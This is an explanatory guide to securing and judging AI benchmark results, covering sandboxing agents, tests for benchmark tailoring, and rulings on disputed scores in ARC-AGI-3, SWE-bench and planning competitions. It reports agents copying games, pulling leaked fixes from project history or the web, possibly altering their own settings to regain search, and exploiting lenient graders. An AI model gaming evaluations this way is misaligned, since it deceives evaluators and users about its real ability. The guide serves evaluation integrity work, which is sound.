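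*Counting resets* means that each time the agent restarts a level, it counts against the agent. Competition mode also prevents it from restarting a whole game. This works only if the software enforces the rule. ARC Prize introduced competition mode on 9 March 2026, and its changelog recorded a fix on 17 April for full game resets that were still happening in that mode. Even a correct count covers only the official game, so an agent with a private copy could reset that copy a thousand times without any of those resets being counted.

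*Removing the game's name and every mention of the benchmark* makes it harder for the agent to look up a solution or recall one from its training. A model that trained on recordings of the public games may still recognise one from its first screen. Rodionov acknowledges this risk for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both came out after the games were public.

*Cutting off the open internet* keeps a coding agent from downloading published solutions or copies of the source code. The agent still needs a connection to its language model, so Rodionov lets it reach only OpenAI's services and turns web search off. Rodionov notes that a capable agent might try to turn search back on by changing its own settings, though none has done so in the current setup. An organiser should therefore enforce the block outside the agent's machine. Even then, the block doesn't cover any tools the model's provider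 runs on its own servers.

*Reviewing the logs* is the only one of these safeguards that can reveal a leak nobody thought of. It can also show whether agents used a known one, as Rodionov's audit of old runs did. But logs can be ambiguous, as Rodionov's wording about the second game suggests, and they leave out anything the setup didn't record. They are also long. Rodionov's main follow-up study covered 400 playthroughs, and a typical one lasted more than four hours. An organiser could search all the logs automatically for new processes, network requests and file access outside the agent's folder, then read those from suspicious runs and a random sample of the rest.

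One small experiment combined several of these safeguards. *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method* (Kai, 2026), written by the writer Daniel Miessler's AI assistant, describes agents that could reach only their language model and a program that passed moves to the game. They won 18 of the 25 public games. All 48 recorded sessions passed an automatic check, and a separate reviewer who looked for unfair help didn't overturn the result. The audit isn't independent, because the people and software behind the experiment also organised it. Kai also points out that the audit couldn't rule out training on the games, which isolating the agent's machine can't prevent.

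An organiser should test the barriers before relying on them. RoboARC ran 46,662 stress episodes to check that no strange command could earn an undeserved success. The designers of the grid puzzle could run a similar test by giving a strong coding agent the standard setup and telling it to get a copy of the game by any means. The agent should have few other instructions, because agents with few instructions were the most likely to find the leaks in Rodionov's setup. The designers should repeat the test whenever a much stronger model comes out.

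## Test whether a high score is tailored to the benchmark

A secure test machine stops an agent from copying the game during a run, but the agent's developers may have built it around the benchmark long before. A judge who suspects this can use any of six checks. The easiest needs only two scores, which may already exist, and the one that takes the most work requires setting the agent up on a different benchmark.

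### Compare public and held-out scores

Developers can study a benchmark's public items but not its held-out ones, so a system tailored to the public items should do worse on the held-out ones. Scores on the two sets will also differ somewhat by chance, because the sets contain different items.

In an invented example, an agent averages 90% on 25 public games and 60% on 55 private ones. Its scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 35 points in each set. The standard error of the gap is:

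35 × √(1/25 + 1/55) ≈ 8.4 points

The 30-point gap is about 3.6 standard errors. If both sets were random draws from one pool of games, an agent with no special preparation would show a gap this large less than once in 2,000 comparisons.

The assumed standard deviation of 35 is deliberately cautious, since scores between 0 and 100 that average 90 can't have one much above 30. Outsiders have to assume a figure for ARC-AGI-3's hidden games because ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public games, as Stanford's AIMS Lab notes.

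When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results agree within a fixed, stated range.

| Benchmark | Which score should be higher | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

In the invented example, the 15-point tolerance is only about 1.8 standard errors, so an agent that isn't tailored to the benchmark would exceed it about one time in 13. Adding private games would hardly help, because with 25 public games the standard error can't fall below 7 points.

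The 3-point range is narrow because ARC Prize matched the ARC-AGI-2 sets for difficulty, so that performance on one would predict performance on another, according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*. Even so, 3 points looks too strict. A system that can solve half of all such tasks will have a standard error of about 4.6 points on the 120 semi-private ones. Even if it scored exactly 50% on the public set, its semi-private score would fall outside the range about half the time. Matching the sets reduces this variation somewhat, but a gap of 4 or 5 points is still weak evidence of tailoring.

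Both scores also have to come from the same harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same semi-private games with different harnesses. The comparison also stops working when scores are close to 100%. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3, so its public score could be at most 2.3 points higher, even if Anthropic had trained it on every public game.

### Find out which set is harder

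A gap can also mean one set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the private games harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's later policy calls the semi-private games easier. Both could be true if the fully private games are very hard and the semi-private ones fairly easy, but ARC Prize hasn't said that.

The check can't work until someone settles how much easier or harder an untailored agent would find the public games. If it would find them 10 points easier, only 20 of the 30 points in the example need another explanation, which is about 2.4 standard errors. If it would find them 10 points harder, 40 points need explaining, or 4.7 standard errors. If it would find them 30 points easier, the difference in difficulty explains the whole gap.

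Model scores are weak evidence of whether the public games are easier than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, but this could be because they are easier or because they were in its training data. A model that predates the games would be better evidence because it could not have trained on them, but the best one at launch scored 0.50%, too low for a useful comparison.

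Human results are better. In the data released with ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The rate ranged from 2 of 14 on one game to 10 of 10 on another. ARC Prize also tested the private games on people but hasn't released those results. It could publish one average for each hidden set without revealing anything about the games. People and machines don't always find the same games hard, so these averages wouldn't be conclusive, but they would at least show which way to expect a gap.

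### A small gap may hide training on lookalikes

Developers can train a model on tasks like a benchmark's private ones without ever seeing them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A developer asks a model to invent and solve more tasks of the same kind, checks the answers with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. This can produce millions of tasks. The private tasks then resemble ones the model has already practised, so scores on the public and private sets rise together and the gap between them stays small.

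ARC Prize thinks something like this happened to its first two benchmarks. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted. In that code, for example, the digit 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, concede that they can't tell whether companies trained on ARC material deliberately and can't measure how much the training helped. The colour code is public, so the trace isn't evidence that any private task leaked.

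Some training of this kind is open and within the rules. The team that won the 2025 contest, with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, relied heavily on synthetic data. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* disclosed at the time that OpenAI's o3 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training set before scoring 75.7% on the semi-private tasks. These scores are still evidence that the systems can do ARC tasks they haven't seen, but weaker evidence about other kinds of tasks.

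ARC Prize's policy therefore treats a gap that narrows over time as a possible sign that the semi-private set has been exposed. Improvements in models can also narrow the gap, so a narrowing gap is a reason to run another check.

### Change details that shouldn't matter

A judge can instead alter the items, starting with details irrelevant to the answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits in ARC's grids with symbols such as "?" and "#", then ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the public evaluation tasks.

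| Tasks | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The puzzles are the same, so harder rules can't explain the drop of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1. Beger and colleagues think the model has overfitted to the digits. In their other experiments, models sometimes treated the digits as quantities. For a puzzle where the right rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number.

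Another possible explanation is that language models read grids of punctuation less well than grids of digits. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 stands for magenta and 6 for green, would help to separate the two explanations. If the score drops as much with shuffled digits, the unfamiliar symbols aren't the cause. The experiment was also preliminary and used a single model.

Changing a game's rules is more revealing but brings back the problem of difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by mostly making the games easier. They took agents trained on 17 Atari games and tested them on about 30 variations. In one version of *Freeway*, the cars stand still, so the chicken only has to walk across.

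In *Pong*, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. Blüml and colleagues kept that paddle still whenever the ball was heading for the agent. Agents that had learned the shortcut then did worse, although the ball moved as before.

Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score over the whole set of variations. Agents that work with a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost the least, 20%. One agent, IMPALA, scored lower but stayed above expert human level on average, so a drop doesn't always mean a poor result.

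As a control, 128 people each played one of 15 games and then a variation of it, and they handled the change far better than the agents did. They always played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice. That practice may have hidden a small increase in difficulty, but it can't explain why agents failed on easier games.

Nobody had hand-coded these shortcuts. If a system's score drops after a change to the benchmark, the system depends on the detail that changed, but the drop doesn't show whether its developers intended that.

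### What altered robot tasks add

Researchers have made similar changes to LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with success rates above 90% on the standard tasks nearly collapsed when objects started in different positions. On one group of tasks, a model called Pi0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and Pi0 never did, a difference that did not show up in the standard scores.

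*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven conditions, including lighting, camera angle and the robot's starting pose, and found that success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but further tests suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. So a judge should also make some changes that ought to alter what the system does, such as asking for a different object, and check that the system responds to them.

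A newer model held up better. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports a fall from 98.0% to 75.0% on the worst-affected group of tasks, and a score of 78.4% across all roughly 10,000 altered tasks. The paper also notes that, for six of the seven kinds of change, the official instruction ends with an added label such as "table 1". A model that fails after a change of background might therefore be reacting partly to the odd wording. Judges should inspect a few altered items before drawing conclusions from the scores.

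### Write new items

Entirely new items are a stronger test than altered ones, but it is harder to know how difficult they are. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, wrote 50 new puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1 and compared them with the 400 public training puzzles. They asked five models to use each puzzle's rule in five ways:

- write a program that applies it
- tell correct examples from faulty ones
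- make a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

The models passed all five parts on 21% to 58% of the public puzzles and on 1% to 8% of the new ones.

Familiarity with the public puzzles probably explains some of this, since developers have reportedly trained models on them. But the new puzzles may also be harder. The team kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues solved it. It ran no formal human study and guesses that the set lies between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty.

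The researchers also changed the faulty examples. For the public puzzles they used old mistakes by human players, many of them obvious, and for the new puzzles they used mistakes made for those puzzles. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 8% of the human mistakes on the public puzzles and 47% on the new ones. A judge who commissions new items should have people from outside the team solve both the old and new items, and should keep everything else about the test the same.

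### Switch off hand-written parts one at a time

If the entrant has provided switches, as Reki's developer did for the ARC-AGI-3 contest, the judge can turn off each hand-written rule and run the test again. If the score drops, the rule was helping on the benchmark. To find out whether the rule is tailored to it, the judge has to repeat the comparison on other games. If the rule adds 30 points on the benchmark and nothing elsewhere, it is probably tailored.

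*Explore Before You Solve* (2026) illustrates how much the meaning of a score depends on the benchmark's items. It argues that all 25 of ARC-AGI-3's public games can be won without intelligent exploration, for instance by repeating a single action. Even so, its agent scored 21% on these games, while agents that didn't explore scored zero. If that's right, the public games can show that exploring changes the result, but not how much good exploration would help in a game that needs it. The developer of the third-placed entry at ARC Prize's June milestone had a similar problem. According to ARC Prize's report, checks on the public games did not reliably predict results on the contest leaderboard.

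Switching off one part at a time can miss parts that do the same job. Suppose an agent for the grid puzzle has the rules "pick up small shapes" and "pick up yellow shapes". Either rule leads it to the key, so removing one changes nothing, and the judge might conclude that neither matters. Removing both would show that the agent needs at least one of them. Ten rules make 45 pairs, so the judge will have to pick the pairs that seem likely to overlap.

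The test also requires repeat runs. In *PotARCin*, GPT-5.4 passed 185 of the 400 public puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. So 39 puzzles went from pass to fail even though no rule had been disabled. A judge who saw the same change after disabling a rule could easily blame the rule.

This check works well for a harness, because the judge can run the same model without the harness. ARC Prize did this with the Duke harness, on games the harness's builders hadn't targeted. The check doesn't work for knowledge inside a trained model, because nobody can remove the effect of a million practice puzzles.

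### Make the planner's simulator slightly wrong

When an agent plans with a simulator, the judge can alter the scored environment without changing the agent's simulator. In the grid puzzle, for example, each scored move could fail 2% of the time, leaving the agent in place. If any lost move ruins the plan, a copier that plays its 12 planned moves without looking would finish about 78% of the time. One that looks at the screen and repeats lost moves would always finish, in about 12.2 moves on average.

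Changing a rule instead tests whether an agent can correct its model when the simulator is wrong. If the scored door needs two keys and the simulator's door needs one, the copier will arrive with one key and be unable to open the door. It may keep pushing, or it may explore and correct its model. Only an agent that corrects its model is much use to someone whose simulator has mistakes.

Failing this test doesn't count against an agent whose users will have an exact simulator. The judge should also try differences of several sizes, because any planner will fail if its simulator is wrong enough.

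The same trick can expose a hidden copy of the game. Suppose an entrant says its agent learns each game from scratch. The judge changes one arbitrary rule, such as which colour of door a key opens, in the scored version only. An agent that learns from play will have no strong expectation and will find out by trying, while an agent with a copy of the old version will go straight to the wrong door. A model that remembers the public game from training will make the same mistake, so the judge would need the logs to tell the two apart, just as RoboARC's researchers used logs to work out how their agents planned.

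### Try a different benchmark

A system tailored to a whole family of tasks may score just as well on any hidden set from that family. The best check for this kind of tailoring, and the one that takes the most work, is to test the system on a second benchmark that needs the same ability but looks different. If the first benchmark uses coloured grids, another set of coloured grids would miss a system that its makers had prepared for coloured grids in general.

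ARC Prize's own results include some large contrasts.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |

The last two models may have been trained for ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, but their scores could have other explanations. The games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles don't, and the results page doesn't name the harness, which alone could make a large difference. The scores do show that 80% on ARC-AGI-2 was a very poor guide to these two models' ability in unfamiliar games.

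When a system scores lower on a new benchmark, other systems' scores help show whether the new benchmark is harder or the system was tailored to the old one. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that every kind of system did 2.5 to 3 times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize made the new puzzles harder on purpose, which should lower everyone's scores. If one entry falls much further than others that started at the same level, tailoring becomes a better explanation.

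For academic researchers, a second benchmark may be the only independent check available. *Schema* (2026) notes that ARC Prize doesn't release its hidden games for general academic use, so the paper's ARC-AGI-3 results cover only the 25 public games. It partly makes up for this by also covering two other benchmarks. Rodionov, whose coding agents nearly reached the maximum score on the public games, says that a claim of generality would need tests on hidden games and other kinds of interactive tasks.

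The judge should ask what the developers changed between benchmarks. A new adapter to read a different screen is unavoidable. But if they also rewrote the prompts and chose new tools, the result is evidence that the team can build good agents for two benchmarks, and it remains unclear whether the original agent's high score was tailored to its benchmark.

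## Rule on a disputed result and tell it apart from benchmark gaming

Arguments over a high score usually mix up whether the entry broke a rule with whether its score supports the claim people make for it. Checks for tailoring mostly help with the second question. An organiser who treats the two questions as one will sometimes punish a team that did nothing wrong, or leave a misleading score alone because nobody cheated.

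### Four combinations

| | Score supports the claim | Score doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | J1, a hand-written planner in a category for hand-written planners | FF-Replan, which threw away most of the information about probabilities |
| Rules broken | GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs, which went over the cost limit | A planner that carried out forbidden actions because of a server bug |

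Three of these cases come from the 2004 International Planning Competition, the first with a probabilistic planning track. In a probabilistic planning problem, an action has several possible outcomes, and the description gives the probability of each.

Younes, Littman and colleagues report that competitors in the track received programs that generated two types of problem, Blocksworld and Boxworld. A separate category allowed hand-written rules for these problems, and J1, from Purdue University, won it. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) report in *FF-Replan* that J1 reached the goal in every run of 14 such problems. This supports the claim that people can write good rules for these problems, which is all the category was meant to test.

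The server bug affected Tireworld, in which a car crosses a map with a 15% chance of a flat tyre on each move and is stuck if it has a flat and no spare. The best possible plan succeeds about 57% of the time, so it would reach the goal in all 30 runs only about once in 20 million sets of 30. A planner from two American universities, listed as planner C, did so because the server let it carry out actions that the problem's rules disabled. Younes and colleagues marked the result as anomalous, and nothing in their account suggests that the team knew about the bug.

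GPT-6 Astra's runs are the reverse case. They cost more than ARC Prize's own policy allows, which would undermine a claim about cost. But the extra spending doesn't give the model any information about a game's rules, so the score is still evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar games.

### FF-Replan won by planning as if nothing would go wrong

FF-Replan kept the rules and won the overall prize in 2004. It works in four steps:

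1. Rewrite the problem so that each action has only its most likely outcome.
2. Give the rewritten problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance.
3. Follow FF's plan until something happens that the plan didn't predict.
4. Plan again from the new position.

The probabilities serve only to pick the likeliest outcome. After that, the program plans as if that outcome were certain.

This worked because 14 of the 20 problems were Blocksworld or Boxworld, where an action's most likely outcome is the one the planner needs, and the planner can try again after a failure. In Blocksworld, it stacks blocks that slip and fall onto the table a quarter of the time. In Boxworld, it delivers boxes by lorry and plane, and a lorry gets lost one time in five.

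The runner-up, mGPT, did take the probabilities into account. Adding up the 30 runs per problem that Yoon and colleagues list gives these totals.

| Problems | Total runs | FF-Replan reached the goal | mGPT reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Blocksworld and Boxworld problems | 420 | 360 | 150 |
| 6 other problems | 180 | 54 | 106 |

In Tireworld, the best plan makes detours to pick up spare tyres. FF-Replan misses these detours because it plans as if tyres never go flat. It drives the shortest route of nine moves, which succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, or about 23%. In the version without a repair service, it reached the goal in 7 of 30 runs, also about 23%.

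In Zeno Travel, an attempt to finish boarding a plane works only one time in 20, and otherwise nothing happens. FF-Replan used a simplified version of the problem that kept only each action's most likely outcome, so its plans had no way to board a plane. FF-Replan never reached the goal, even though a planner only had to keep trying to board.

The organisers had foreseen this kind of planner and designed Exploding Blocksworld so that replanning would do badly. A block may detonate when the planner puts it down and destroy whatever is underneath. A careful plan succeeds 49% of the time. FF-Replan succeeded in only 3 of 30 runs, but it still ranked ahead of every other official entrant on this problem because none of them succeeded at all.

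FF-Replan didn't enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues later ran a newer version on that year's problems. This version treats every possible outcome as something the planner can choose, as if a driver could decide not to get a flat tyre. It succeeded in an average of 77% of runs across the nine problem types, compared with 54% for the official winner.

The 2004 organisers were right to accept the result. It supports the claim that FF-Replan did best on those 20 problems, which is useful to anyone whose mistakes are easy to correct, but not the claim that it was best at planning under uncertainty. FF-Replan's own developers called it a strawman and attributed its success to problems that didn't test what makes planning with probabilities difficult.

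### Better problems did what a new rule couldn't

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems such a planner gets wrong, and called them "probabilistically interesting". In the informal summary by treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, a problem has to meet three conditions:

- There is more than one path to the goal.
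- The planner's choices, and not only luck, affect which path it takes.
- There is a dead end that the planner can make more or less likely by its choice, and both choices leave some chance of reaching the goal.

Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to get the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcomes treats climbing down as safe and chooses it because it is shorter. One variant penalizes unlikely outcomes and so calls for help, but it does badly on many other problems.

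The grid puzzle isn't interesting in this sense even if some moves fail at random, because a failure wastes only one move. Suppose the designers add a pit beside the 12-move route, so that the agent has a 10% chance of falling in at each of two cells, and there is also a safe route of 16 moves. A replanner takes the short route and loses 19% of its runs, while a planner that uses the probabilities takes the safe route and loses none.

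The organisers could have banned planners that discard probabilities, but the ban would have been hard to word because FF-Replan does use the probabilities once. It would also have ruled out good later work. *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* (Geißer, Speck and Keller, 2019) describes PROST, the winner in 2011 and 2014, which makes its first estimates on a version of the problem with only the most likely outcomes. The 2018 winner also guided its search with a simplified version that left out chance. Both planners then searched with the real probabilities.

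According to Geißer and colleagues, the field responded to the dominance of planners like FF-Replan by shifting to probabilistically interesting problems. Such problems test every later entry without anyone having to read its code. Yoon and colleagues suggested running a replanner while designing a competition and choosing some problems on which it does badly. They also wanted a range, from deterministic problems to highly random ones. That seems wise, because if every problem were a trap for one method, users would learn little about ordinary problems where replanning is enough.

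### How the disputed practices relate to other gaming

Benchmark gaming means raising a score without having the ability the score is supposed to show. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving its purpose, whether or not anyone intends to. FF-Replan's victory was a mild case of specification gaming, and NetHack bots staying on the safest level to collect points is another example.

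| Practice | What raises the score | Can permission and disclosure make it legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the real simulator | Exact predictions | Yes, if the claim is about planning with known rules |
| Writing rules by hand | A developer's knowledge | Yes, if the claim isn't about learning those rules |
| Training on test items | Remembered answers | Hardly ever, since the items no longer test anything new |
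| Selective reporting | Attempts that the score leaves out | Yes, if the score is labelled as the best of several attempts |
| Exploiting the grader | A fault in the scoring program | No, though it makes a useful bug report |
| Specification gaming | A gap between the scoring rule and its purpose | The rules usually permit it already, but the wider claim still fails |

All six practices can produce a score that means less than readers think. The two disputed ones, unlike most of the others, involve real work on the task. The copier does find a route, and whoever writes a good rule by hand does understand the game. Once everyone knows how an entry got its score, it can support a narrower claim.

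Selective reporting depends almost entirely on what the developers leave out. SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark, warns that teams can report pass@N as pass@1, presenting the result of several attempts at each task as if the agent had only one. If an agent has a 40% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The real gain is usually smaller because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. The Schema harness's developers also kept the better of two runs on some games, but they disclosed it.

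Disclosure doesn't help much when the grader is faulty. A team that announces "our agent submits blank answers, and the grader accepts them" is being honest, but its score still isn't evidence of ability.

Specification gaming is harder to spot because the output may look fine. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written the fixes, and they wouldn't have merged many of them. The fixes followed the benchmark's rules, so the scores are valid as a count of tests passed, but they don't measure how much of the work a project would accept.

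### SWE-bench asks for results, and agents found the answers

SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. As OpenAI explains, the agent has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that everything else still works.

Entrants to the SWE-bench leaderboards submit the scoring program's output and the logs of their runs through a public request on GitHub, but they don't have to disclose how they got the results (Martinez and Franch, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, 2025). Martinez and Franch defend this because it lets companies take part without giving away their technology. In a later study, *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), they counted 133 entries to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's set of 500 human-checked tasks, and found that 74 came from industry.

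The drawback of an open ranking is that a judge may not be able to tell what an entry contains. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that only 61 of 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions had a single usable label for the model. SWE-bench partly makes up for this by also running every model in the same minimal software. Readers can use those results to compare models and the open ranking to choose a complete product.

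In 2025, users discovered that agents could read parts of a project's history from after the bug report, including the fix. The SWE-bench team had written code to remove later history, but it didn't remove everything. Team members described this as an ordinary bug and patched it.

On the affected tasks, a developer whose agent looked at the history may have broken no written rule and may not have known the agent did it. But a programmer facing a new bug can't look up a fix that hasn't been written yet, so a pass that came from the history is weak evidence that the agent can fix new bugs.

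Removing the history from one benchmark didn't end the problem. The coding software company Cursor audited runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. In 57% of them, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's history. By then, OpenAI had stopped evaluating models on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which turned out to have a history leak too.

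Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, studied that leak as part of an audit of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect the ability the benchmark is meant to test. They call it a violation only if the record also shows that the agent deliberately used a specific way around the task, and that doing so affected the grade or was meant to.

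| Model | Share of compared SWE-bench Pro tasks with a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The table shows how badly a pass rate can mislead, but it can't show how inclined each model is to cheat, because the setups gave the agents access to different things. Language models made most of the judgements. Two of the researchers checked 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on all of those.

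Luo and colleagues' distinction is close to the one between unsupported claims and broken rules, but what they call a violation needn't break a written rule. An organiser who wants to penalise entrants for such runs should first publish a rule such as "the agent may not look for the project's own fix, either in the project's history or online".

They replay the old exploit after each patch and then let fresh agents try the task, because one patch blocked the recorded exploit but agents could still get the same information another way. The second test matters more, because agents may look somewhere the designers didn't think of.

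### Check whether the benchmark is at fault

Some disputed scores come from faults in the benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find them. It covers two kinds of validity, and how benchmarks report their results:

- Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability in question.
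- Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if, and only if, the agent succeeded.

Its items include clearing out leftovers from earlier tasks, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, and writing a program that solves each task to prove it can be solved. Designers should also look into odd results. For example, an agent that succeeds only on the hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

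Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

| Benchmark | Measured error |
|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that returns nothing succeeds on 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | An agent can score 100% without completing any task |
| KernelBench | The grader overstates correct code by 31 percentage points |
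| WebArena | The grader overstates performance by 5.2% |
| CVE-Bench | Using the checklist removed 33 percentage points of overstatement |

The τ-bench result is a good test of any procedure for ruling on disputed results. Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the right response is to refuse. The grader scores silence the same as a refusal, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, three points more than an agent based on GPT-4o that tried to do the tasks. Entering the silent agent would have broken no rule, and disqualifying it would have left the grader's fault in place for everyone else.

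Graders can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined SWE-bench tests that demand details the bug report never mentioned. As an upper limit, if every result that might change in an entry's favour did change, the joint leaders on Verified would fall to third and fourth, and an entry in joint sixth place would rise to second. METR found that the grader had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 bug reports, which is a small sample. A judge should be slow to treat a gap of a few tasks between two entries as meaningful in either direction.

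### A procedure for ruling

The judge can take the same steps in every case:

1. Read the claim that the benchmark published, then the claim the entrant or the press is making. If the second is broader, the dispute may be about a headline.
2. List every aid the entry used, in training and in the test: simulator access, saved states, hand-written rules, tools, extra attempts and anything it could look up. Ask the entrant to confirm the list.
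3. Compare the list with the rules as they stood on the day of entry.
4. Run the checks that could change the answer, starting with the cheapest. Look for faults in the benchmark as well as in the entry.
5. Answer the two questions separately, and publish the reasons with the ruling.

| Rules kept? | Claim supported? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Yes | No | Relabel the score, or move it to another track |
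| No | Yes | Correct whatever the breach affected, and let the rest stand |
| No | No | Invalidate the result |

The two questions need different standards of proof. The entrant should have to support the claim, because the entrant benefits from it and knows how the system works, while the organiser should have to prove any breach. If the evidence is unclear, as with the log that seemed to show one of Rodionov's agents starting a second game, the organiser can decline to certify the score without accusing anyone.

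Relabelling works for whole benchmarks too. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its benchmark site. SWE-bench marks each result with the version of its minimal software and warns that results from the first and second versions may not be comparable.

When a breach is minor, the fairest response is to correct only the results it affected. In 2004, a French planner completed only 27 of its 30 runs of Zeno Travel within the time limit, reaching the goal in all 27. The organisers scored the missing three as zero, so the planner lost second place in one track, but they kept its other scores.

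ARC Prize publishes its sanctions for serious breaches in advance. It investigates if it has reason to believe that someone targeted its hidden tasks or manipulated a result. Its board makes a recommendation after consulting an independent academic panel. ARC Prize can then remove the result from its verified leaderboard, publicly declare it invalid, and bar the party from future testing, permanently if necessary. Board members and staff with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing that company or publishing its results.

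Those powers are sensible. The public notice matters most, because removing a result quietly leaves the old headlines uncorrected. But the policy sets no scale of penalties for different offences and doesn't mention a right to reply or appeal. It also puts the board in charge of disputes that may affect the foundation's own reputation. An organiser who borrows the policy could let the panel make the final decision and give the entrant a fixed time to respond. Permanent exclusion should require evidence of deceit, because an honest team can misread a rule.

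### Why new rules shouldn't reach back

A disputed result often reveals a gap in the rules. The organiser will want to close the gap and may want to apply the new rule to the entry that exposed it.

Entrants can't follow a rule that doesn't exist yet. Retroactive rules also penalise the most open teams most, because the organiser knows what they did. On SWE-bench, where more than half of the Verified submissions lack a usable model label, a retroactive rule about models would mainly catch teams that had labelled theirs properly, and later entrants would learn to disclose less.

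The best counterargument is that some conduct, such as copying the answer file, is plainly wrong even if no rule mentions it. A general clause can prohibit such conduct in advance, for example "An entry may not get its score from answers or grader faults." That is more specific than PHYRE's appeal to the "spirit of the benchmark".

A misleading score does harm for as long as it stays up, but the organiser doesn't need a new rule to fix it. The organiser can relabel the old score as soon as evidence shows that it doesn't support the claim, and apply the new rule, with its penalties, from the next round. If the scoring program was wrong, the organiser should rescore every entry, including those that nobody complained about.

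ARC Prize warns that some of its older verified results may not meet its current criteria, which suggests it leaves them in place. That is fair to entrants, though a mark beside each of these results would help readers.

### The three agents get their rulings

The grid puzzle was published as a test of working out unfamiliar rules from scored moves. Its designers now ban hand-written rules about particular colours or shapes, as well as simulator calls during the test. The right ruling depends on when each agent entered and what its developer disclosed.

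| Agent | Entered before the rules existed | Entered afterwards and disclosed its method | Entered afterwards and hid its method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer, 60 moves | Accept | Accept | Nothing to hide |
| Copier, 12 moves | Relabel as "search with the exact simulator" | List as an unranked baseline | Invalidate, announce it and consider a ban |
| Script-follower, 12 moves | Relabel as "replay of a human solution" | Move to the open track | Invalidate, announce it and consider a ban |

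Like FF-Replan, the copier's early entry followed the rules but avoided the intended problem. Its developer keeps credit for finding the shortest route and loses only the claim to have shown that the agent can learn. The developer who hid the same method after the ban broke a rule and misled the organiser, even though the program and its 12 moves are identical.

If the script-follower's developer says that it learned the route, the designers can move the key and run it again before they rule.

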